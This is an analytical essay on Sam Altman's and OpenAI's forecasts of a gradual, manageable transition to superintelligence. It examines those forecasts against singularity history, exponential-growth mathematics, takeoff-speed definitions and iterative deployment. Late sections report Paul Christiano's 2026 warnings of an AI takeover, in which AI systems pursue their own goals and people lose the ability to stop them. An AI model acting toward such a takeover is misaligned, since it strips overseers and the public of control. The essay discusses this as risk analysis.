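# Predictions by AI leaders that the transition to superintelligence will feel gradual and normal

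## What AI leaders have predicted

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since January 2024 he has repeatedly predicted, in interviews, essays and company posts, that AI will overtake people at nearly all intellectual work and that most people will live through this as a series of manageable changes in a mostly familiar life. This forecast, the gradualness prediction, is about how the change will feel. Altman still expects the technology to speed up science, make the world far richer and do away with whole classes of jobs.

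The fullest statements of the prediction come from Altman and OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. They are similar in tone, but Altman went from mostly discussing AI roughly as capable as people in 2024 to discussing AI far more capable than people by mid-2025.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but speakers define it differently. Altman said at Davos in 2024, "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means." OpenAI's charter, as quoted by VentureBeat in January 2024, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* requires only a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". An AI that needed constant supervision could meet that definition but would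 not meet the charter's.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Salim (2024) recounts in *What is AI superintelligence?* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the idea with a 2014 book of that name. In a late 2025 podcast, which Windows Central partly transcribed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "AGI" might have already "whooshed by"*, Altman suggested defining superintelligence as a system that would do better than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory.

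Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People disagree about how long it will take and, separately, about whether it will be smooth or abrupt. For example, it could proceed smoothly over six months or in sudden jumps over twenty years.

The singularity is a hypothesised period in which AI drives change too fast for people to follow or predict. By that definition, Altman's phrase "gentle singularity" is close to a contradiction, because if people can manage the change, they can still keep up with it. Altman defines neither "singularity" nor "takeoff" in the essay that popularised the phrase. He seems to use "singularity" to mean rapid technological progress, without the bewilderment the word usually implies.

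### 2024: AGI will matter less than people think

In a post OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity", that a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims could do "grievous harm", and that it would be better to adjust to faster progress in small steps. OpenAI's board fired him that November and took him back within days. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2024, VentureBeat's reporter thought he sounded softer and "far less prophetic".

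At a Davos event organised by Bloomberg that week, Altman said that AGI "will change the world much less than we all think" and would also change jobs less than people think, CNBC Africa's *Tech execs say a type of AI that can outdo humans* reported. At another, beside Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, he said that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI came and that people would then go back to doing human things. He expected AGI to be a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a much better model each year. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told CNBC that even once AGI exists, businesses might need "decades" to build it into their work.

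On a World Economic Forum panel, Altman used chess as an analogy. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, commentators expected people to lose interest in the game. It has since become more popular than ever, he said, and almost nobody watches two AIs play each other. The Forum's *Davos 2024* includes this argument and a large qualification, which is that existing techniques for alignment (getting AI systems to act on what people really want) would not carry over to much more powerful systems, and so "we're going to need to invent new things".

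Some of Altman's other remarks were less calm. When the moderator, Fareed Zakaria, asked what people would still be best at, Altman admitted that "it does feel different this time", because general-purpose thinking is so close to what people treasure about themselves. Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT's creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, also reported that Altman expected stress and tension to rise as AGI drew near. With each step, Altman said, thinking of his own firing, "everybody's character gets like +10 crazy points". Rising stress is hard to reconcile with a public that loses interest in two weeks, unless the strain falls mainly on people close to the technology.

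In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 to 5,000 days, or about five and a half to just under fourteen years, gives a range from 2030 to 2038. Altman expected astounding triumphs, such as a space colony, to arrive "incrementally" and then become commonplace. He also wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think.

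The best-known version comes from Altman's interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024. The recording is public (DealBook Summit, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*, 2024), and Heath quoted the main passage in The Verge that week, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expect "and it will matter much less". He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, with faster growth, and then there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". He thought many of the safety concerns belonged to the later stage. He also expected economic disruption to take longer than people think, because society has a lot of inertia. The first couple of years might bring little change, he said, "and then maybe a lot changes".

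People tend to leave out that last sentence when they repeat the remark. McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, took the forecast to be about immediate impact, and the rest of the answer supports that reading. Second-hand accounts vary more. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts Superintelligence Will Threaten Jobs*, relying on Variety, reported that Altman predicted profound economic and social changes as early as the following year, along with an "intense" long-term impact. The direct quotation is better evidence of the timing, though in both versions the large effects come later.

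Altman assumed that researchers would work out how to make superintelligence safe, but said that the global coordination it would also require "seems challenging". Morrow remarked in CNN's *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out* that this assumed a lot.

Heath objected that Altman had changed the meaning of AGI in his DealBook forecast. OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI, and lowering the bar for AGI made it safer to predict that AGI would not matter much. Heath also saw a motive, since OpenAI could leave its exclusive deal with Microsoft once it declared AGI, and the exit clause did not mention superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* later complained that billions of dollars depended on a word with no agreed meaning. According to Willison's *Tracking the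 history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the clause appears to have lapsed on 27 April 2026.

The point about labels seems right, and it makes the 2024 forecast much less surprising. The motive explains less, because it gave OpenAI a reason to play down AGI but no reason to describe superintelligence as gentle, which Altman did next.

### 2025: the gentle description reaches superintelligence

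*Three Observations* still concerned AGI. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so if ten times the resources produce one step, a hundred times produce two. The second is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. The third is that the social and economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps, so each doubling of value requires a smaller increase in intelligence than the last.

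Altman saw no reason for investment to stop because, on his account, the cost of each step in intelligence rises exponentially but its value rises faster and eventually exceeds the cost. This complicates a forecast of calm, since even steady gains in intelligence would change people's lives at an accelerating rate. Altman predicted that life would go on mostly the same only "in the short run". People would spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024, falling in love, hiking and getting into fights online. He expected the long-term changes to be "huge" and wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

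In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He described this transition in the language he had used for AGI four months earlier, but without the time limit. Living through it, he wrote, would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He argued that progress looks steep ahead and flat behind but is one smooth curve, and that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as people stop marvelling at each new ability and start to expect it. The essay ends with the wish that humanity may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence".

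Summaries that quote only the essay's title miss its substantial qualifications. Altman wrote that there would be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and hoped that a much richer world could afford new policies in response. He wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In the next paragraph, he wrote that in other, still very important ways they "are likely going to be wildly different from any time that has come before". His wording is more confident about the differences ("likely") than about the similarities ("may").

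Altman also described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. He wrote that if AI let researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". The first step in his plan for a good outcome is to solve the alignment problem, so the gentle path depends on something nobody had yet done. Altman keeps a sign above his desk that reads "No-one knows what happens next". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, reported him using almost the same words a month after the essay appeared.

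In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected day-to-day life to "feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid AI progress over the next few years, because "the way we live has a lot of inertia". It wrote that daily life "just kept going" after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and that most people were using only a small part of what AI could already do. OpenAI also acknowledged that the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways and that the basic social and economic contract may have to change, and it called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic".

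OpenAI then set out two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, and that society will have time to adapt with ordinary policy. The other holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI said the AI of late 2025 fit the first view, but did not choose between the two for later AI. This is a serious concession, because the prediction of a gradual transition depends on people adapting in the usual way, which they may be unable to do if the second school is right.

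Altman made the boldest version of this prediction on 11 December 2025, in *Ten years* (2025), an OpenAI anniversary post that he signed. The post said OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years. Altman expected the future "to feel weird", but thought that in some sense everyday life and people's deepest concerns would "change very little". In another sense, people in 2035 would be able to do things that are hard to imagine now. The prediction of little change now included life after superintelligence, which in December 2024 had been the point where "maybe a lot changes". Altman's timeline soon shortened too. At a summit in India in 2026, he put early forms of superintelligence within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

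Around the same time as the anniversary post, Altman said the older forecast had more or less come true. On the podcast that Windows Central transcribed, he said AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and "it didn't change the world that much", though it would in the long term. He also regretted that "we never defined that", and the lack of a definition makes it easy to declare the forecast fulfilled.

### Four claims in one

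These texts mix together four claims, some of which could be true without the others: that AI's capability rises smoothly, that daily life changes little, that people adapt to whatever does change, and that the things people value most stay the same. For example, AI could improve smoothly and still eliminate most office jobs, or it could improve overnight while most homes and offices stay the same for years.

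The claim about capability is the easiest to test. It would count against the claim if one new model gained as much, on a measure chosen in advance, as the earlier trend would have delivered in years. OpenAI's November post suggests two measures, the length of the tasks that AI can complete and the price of a given level of ability. The company's figures for the fall in price vary widely, which makes a break from the trend hard to identify. Altman gave a fall of tenfold a year in February 2025, and OpenAI gave fortyfold in November. Altman's own example, a 150-fold drop between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, works out at roughly thirtyfold a year or more.

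A smooth transition can also be fast. Progress could accelerate enough to fit ten years of research into a month without any sudden jump, and nobody living through that month would call it gradual. Dated forecasts are therefore more useful than the word "gradual". In June 2025 Altman thought that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. In November OpenAI expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The November forecast would miss if AI made no discoveries in 2026, but also if it made a major one, because capability would then have advanced faster than OpenAI expected.

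Some of the predictions about daily life are easier to test than others. Surveys of how people use their time could have refuted the prediction that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. The prediction of two weeks of public alarm could also have been tested, but nobody agreed on when the two weeks began. OpenAI's prediction that life will feel "surprisingly constant" has no date or threshold. It would be fair to count it as wrong if, within a few years, there were a large shift in how many hours people work, what they do in those hours or how they spend the rest of the day. OpenAI could still reply that it only predicted how life would *feel*. No outcome could refute the DealBook version, in which maybe little changes and then maybe a lot does.

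Altman states the claim about adaptation most broadly, saying that people "are capable of adapting to almost anything". His historical example is job change after the industrial revolution, which is an odd example of fast adaptation because industrialisation took generations. Evidence against the claim would be workers who lose a trade to AI and years later still have nothing comparable, a lasting rise in distress, or governments that repeatedly regulate AI systems only after those systems are no longer in use. But Altman gives no deadline, and speaks of looking back "in a few decades". Over that long a period, almost any society that survives will look as if it adapted. The claim also makes the prediction that daily life will stay the same harder to disprove. When a whole class of jobs disappears, life has plainly changed for the people who held them, but a defender of the prediction can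 move those jobs from the list of things that stay constant to the list of things people get used to.

Altman's claim that what people value most will last is close to unfalsifiable as he usually puts it, with families, games and lakes as his examples. People loved their families through plagues and world wars, so their doing so in the 2030s would not show that the decade was gentle. He also makes a narrower claim, that people care about other people and "don't care very much about machines", and that this will last. That would be wrong if large numbers of people came to prefer the company of AI to that of friends, or AI performers to human ones. The continued popularity of human chess supports Altman's view, but much of its appeal is the contest between people. People may be more willing to accept machines in work they value for its result. On the same Davos panel, Marc Benioff, the head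 of the software company Salesforce, suggested that within a couple of years a digital moderator might be in Zakaria's chair, "maybe doing a pretty good job".

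## The argument that progress is one smooth curve

Altman expects people to cope mainly because exponential progress, as he writes in *The Gentle Singularity*, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He asks readers to consider how wild a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what those five years were really like. He reasons that the coming years look just as wild now, and will probably feel manageable too.

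The essay credits nobody for this argument, but other writers were making it nearly twenty years earlier. They were arguing against the older view that smarter-than-human machines would cause a sharp break in history.

### The singularity as a rupture

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to the late John von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero.

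Ulam's recollection doesn't include a mechanism. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during World War II, proposed one in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

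Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon after. He thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible. His prediction conflicts with the view that people will absorb the change gradually.

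### Kurzweil's curve and Kelly's objection

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the same transformation as Vinge but argued that the path to it would be smooth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that computing and other information technologies had been improving exponentially for a very long time, and that the growth rate was itself rising. By comparing the processing power of chips with a rough estimate for the brain, he placed the singularity in the 2040s. He accepted that growth would remain finite, so the curve has no mathematical break, but he expected change to become too fast for an unaided human mind to follow. In a later essay, *Reinventing humanity*, he described the singularity as a period that would be brought about by three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought the genetics revolution had already started.

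Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with their machines. Altman's essay has a trace of this idea. The sentence before the one about the smooth curve ends with "the merge happens slowly".

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. His mathematical objection was that an exponential curve always seems to shoot upwards where the chart ends. One of Kurzweil's charts, which showed major events coming faster and faster, stopped thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening right then. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was due that year. Philip Winston later illustrated the point with a series of pictures. In the first, the curve turns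 vertical at the right-hand edge. In the next, the curve continues for ten more years, the part that was vertical lies flat, and a new vertical part has appeared at the edge. Altman's sentence describes the same effect.

Kelly also thought that people living through a transition of this kind would not notice it, and gave the invention of language as an example. He joked that if a caveman announced at the campfire that they were all talking, the others would suspect him of having drunk too much. Kelly predicted that over the next hundred years life would "appear to be ordinary and not discontinuous" while something new developed.

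Kelly's view resembles Altman's, but his reasoning is different and less comforting. Altman expects people to notice the changes and get used to them, while Kelly expected people to miss the most important change because they would not yet have the concepts to recognise it. He thought that the general speeding-up would help to hide it. Kelly (2009) also wrote in *A New Kind of Mind* that cheap and ubiquitous AI would disrupt people's lives hundreds of times more than electrification had.

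Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that Kelly had misread the metaphor. He said he meant the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that an outside observer can hardly see past, and that nothing has to become infinite there. This answers the objection about infinity, but it leaves the singularity as a limit on foresight, which could move forward as people do.

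Altman's essay opens with the same image: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." It is a strange image for a reassuring essay. According to general relativity, someone who falls into a large enough black hole feels nothing unusual on crossing the horizon but can never get out.

### The mathematics

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows, at every moment, in proportion to its current size. If it starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate r, then after t years it is

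x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. Now choose any date t, call it "the present", and divide the whole curve by its value on that date. The quantity s years later, as a multiple of its present value, is

x(t + s) / x(t) = e^(rs)

The date t no longer appears, so the curve with the present set to 1 looks the same whether it is drawn in 1800 or in 2026.

Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, so r is about 0.69. Five years ago it was 1/32 of today's level, and in five years it will be 32 times today's level. On an ordinary chart of those ten years, the growth up to today takes up the bottom 3% of the height, and the next five years take up the rest. A new ten-year chart centered on the date five years from now will have the same shape, with the part that looks steep today in its bottom 3%.

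The bend disappears on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, because exponential growth becomes a straight line. Kelly mistakenly wrote that both axes should be logarithmic, although the chart of historical events he was criticising does have two logarithmic axes.

Altman is therefore right that no date on an exponential curve is special. A forecaster would be mistaken to conclude that something must break where the curve seems to turn upwards, because the position of that turn depends on where the chart ends.

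The argument does not show that the pace is bearable, because the curve also has the same shape at every growth rate. Changing r only stretches or squeezes the time axis. An economy that grows by 3% a year follows the same curve as something that doubles every year, but takes about 23 times as long to reach each level. In the table, today's level is 1.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Level five years ago | Level in five years | Time to grow 32-fold |
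|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 0.86 | 1.16 | 117 years |
| 19% | 4 years | 0.42 | 2.4 | 20 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 0.03 | 32 | 5 years |

Someone in the 3% world who looks a century in each direction and someone in the 100% world who looks five years in each direction both see a curve that is flat behind and vertical ahead. But the first society has four or five generations to adjust to a change that the second has to absorb in about five years.

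The flat part of the curve is also poor evidence that the past was calm. It looks flat because the past is plotted on the same scale as a much larger present. With yearly doubling, every past five-year period had its own 32-fold rise, and the curve would look the same whether people at the time found that rise easy or dreadful. The real support for Altman's conclusion is his claim that the years since 2020 passed without much upheaval. That is an ordinary inference from the past to the future, and the shape of the curve adds little to it.

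The argument from experience works only if people respond to proportional change, so that each doubling feels about as large as the one before. If they respond to absolute amounts, yearly doubling would feel more and more abrupt, since each year adds as much as all the previous years combined. A smooth cause can also have sudden effects. A frozen lake that warms at a steady rate stays solid for weeks and then melts. Similarly, if an AI system can already do most of an accountant's work, a slight improvement might turn it from a helpful tool for accountants into a replacement for them.

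Altman also does not specify what the curve measures. In *Three Observations* he had described intelligence as the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and its value as growing super-exponentially. Resources, intelligence and value cannot all follow one exponential curve, and what people feel in their lives is presumably closest to the value. The equations above also do not apply if r rises over time, as it would if AI sped up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

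Even a smooth curve can be hard to predict. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how quickly an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. For example, something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but if it doubles every nine months, it grows about ten-thousandfold. This matters because people need some idea of what is coming in order to prepare for it.

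In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, which is to Altman's credit as a forecaster of technology. But the comparison also means that the part of the curve that now looks flat was steeper than nearly everyone outside the companies expected.

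### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) proposed that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but argued that the period had the usual marks of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed profoundly and bewilderingly. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced the fusion of humanity and machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and kept expanding.

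The economic historian Brad DeLong has taken up Shalizi's idea and spread the change over a longer period. He divides it into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life. He writes that our ancestors would barely recognise the rhythm of a working day now, even in the oldest professions.

If Shalizi and DeLong are right, Altman's prediction has a precedent. People have already lived through a transformation that would have sounded incredible beforehand. Most of them lived it one ordinary day at a time, and their descendants consider the result normal.

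The industrial revolution is much better evidence that change can be continuous than that it can be gentle. Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies treat men and women "like straw dogs", ritual objects thrown away after use, and he dates the end of his singularity to the end of the First World War. The leading industrial economies of the nineteenth century also grew by a few per cent a year at most, which puts them near the top row of the table above. We can therefore learn little from their experience about whether people could adapt to the same amount of change in a tenth of the time.

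### What "slow takeoff" means

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings of its answers, turned the smooth curve into a testable forecast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this to happen, and also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

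Christiano called this takeoff slow because he was comparing it with a scenario in which one group builds AGI and gains overwhelming power almost immediately, with little warning from the economy. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year across the whole world, well above what China alone managed in its fastest decades. Growth of 100% a year could follow within a few years.

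Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in a shorter post, *arguments about fast takeoff*. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have nearly as large an impact as a better one. Somebody would therefore build the worse version first, and it would transform the world before the better one existed. He thought this reasoning had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which traces the gradualist position back to the economist Robin Hanson, reported that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in that debate, expected economic growth to stay fairly ordinary until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

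Christiano's argument creates a problem for Altman's forecast. *Arguments about fast takeoff* says that in a slow takeoff, AGI arrives in a world where "everything is already going crazy". People who expect a fast takeoff, by contrast, imagine a world that looks much like 2018 right up to the decisive moment. Altman predicts both the smooth curve of a slow takeoff and the familiar daily life of the fast-takeoff view. Both predictions can be right only if something keeps powerful AI from greatly affecting most people's lives for years, and a smooth curve gives no reason to expect that.

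Smooth progress in AI can produce a sudden change in the economy. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* separates AI-driven output from the rest and observes that AI could improve steadily for years while its share of output remained too small to notice. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output would rise by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. The first one-year doubling would begin a little over two years after the start, when output had risen by only about a fifth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

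The word "slow" has confused people for years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that readers take it to mean that AGI is far off, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Altman usually speaks only of a slow takeoff, and guesses that he means one that is also continuous. A listener who does not know the technical meaning could easily think he is promising that superintelligence will take decades.

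### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls Altman's company, in 2026. That November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. He began with the point he considered most important, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run things as humans do today, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die during the transition or soon afterwards. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as they could.

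His host was Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, according to the transcript in Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Christiano also called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft. He worried that if a company slowed down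 for safety's sake, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead.

Scott (2026) reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano based his view partly on recent advances in mathematics. Christiano argued that AI had produced more advances there in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but said it also attracts far more money and attention. He agreed that the present pace could not last for ever, but he saw no evidence that it would slow within four years and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

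These figures describe a steep curve. Christiano told Patel that developers would probably have to slow the process somehow, and that there was "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon doubled world output, the takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 definition, because output would not first have doubled over a four-year period.

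But Christiano was worried about AI long before he expected it this soon. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the dates. When Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, he also thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, and saw no conflict between the two. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he described a danger that did not require a sudden jump either. People could hand more and more work to AI systems until they could no longer take it back.

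## Releasing AI in small steps

Even if AI's capability rises smoothly, most people see it rise in steps, because they see it only when a company decides to release a new product. OpenAI tries to keep these steps small, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

Under this policy, a laboratory trains a system and releases a limited version of it. People find uses for the system and ways to abuse it, schools and employers write rules, and the laboratory fixes some of the problems. By the time the next system comes out, people are used to the last one. They compare the two, and the difference looks modest even if several such differences add up to an enormous change.

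In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is very weak by present standards, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution" and blamed it on having imagined AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and that this was already iterative deployment, which in his view can include holding a model back for a while.

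### From goal to forecast

OpenAI explained the policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, writing that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because people would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could also work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI doubted that anyone could plan all this in advance, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also wanted to avoid situations where the world had only one chance to get things right.

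A gradual transition was OpenAI's goal, but the company thought a sudden one was possible. It wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". Even if the transition started slowly, the company expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". It thought AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, partly to give society time to adapt. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

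By 2025 Altman was predicting a gradual transition. In OpenAI's anniversary post that December, he called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said that the rest of the industry had adopted it. He defined it as releasing AI at an early stage, so that people get a sense of what it does and society changes along with it. A few paragraphs later, he forecast little change in daily life. He did not say that this forecast depended on the policy, and he no longer mentioned the rapid final stages.

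OpenAI still allows that the transition may not be gentle. In *Built for broad benefit*, it supports an organisation that could help the world slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, so that society and safety research can keep pace.

The distinction matters because a goal, unlike a forecast, requires somebody to do something. Outsiders can ask whether companies are releasing models in small enough steps and whether governments are using the time they have gained. Altman's forecast is unusual because he helps to decide whether it comes true. It is partly a promise about how fast OpenAI will move, although several companies are developing AI and he controls the pace at only one.

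Altman expects the coming years to feel manageable because the years since 2020 did. But if those years felt manageable partly because companies released their models soon after building them, his inference holds only while companies keep doing so.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* expressed distrust of even the original goal. It compared OpenAI's post to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was already releasing models in steps, but it does identify a weakness in letting OpenAI decide when the threat has become real.

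### How equal steps become one jump

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every six months, and each model can complete tasks twice as long as the last one could. The first can do tasks that take a person one hour. If the laboratory releases every model, the public sees task length double every six months. If it releases only every third model, the public sees no change for eighteen months and then a jump from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

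| Month | Laboratory's best model | Public's best model if every generation comes out | Public's best model if two of three stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 18 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

More generally, if each generation multiplies capability by g and the laboratory releases one generation in every k, each public release is gᵏ times as capable as the last. Just before a release, the laboratory's best unreleased model is gᵏ⁻¹ times as capable as the public one. With g = 2 and k = 3, each public step is eightfold and the laboratory's lead reaches fourfold.

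The laboratory makes the same progress either way, and the public has the same model by month 18, but releasing every generation gives employers more warning. An employer that had used the two-hour and four-hour models would have had a year to prepare for one that could do a full day's work. If the laboratory held those two models back, the employer's first sign would be the eight-hour model. If the employer needed six months to adjust to each doubling, it would finish adjusting just as the next eightfold jump arrived. The laboratory's staff would have seen three equal steps and could honestly describe the progress as smooth.

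Real generations of AI models improve less evenly than this. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that made several months' worth of normal progress in about two. This may be because Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

### The gap in 2026

Early in 2026 the gap between internal and public models seems to have been small. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of February and March at about 12 hours and judged that the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. Going from 12 hours to 16 is less than half a doubling. The estimate for public models was very rough, though, ranging from 5 to 61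 hours.

Much more striking evidence came on September 8, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proved that smooth three-dimensional fluid motion, as the Navier–Stokes equations describe it, can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI produced the proof with an unreleased model, which took 88 hours, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on it in parallel, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, and the model behind them was more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

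GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, had come out that same week. Its part in the project was turning the finished proof into a form that a computer could check, which took 17 hours. So when the public first got Astra, OpenAI was already running something considerably stronger.

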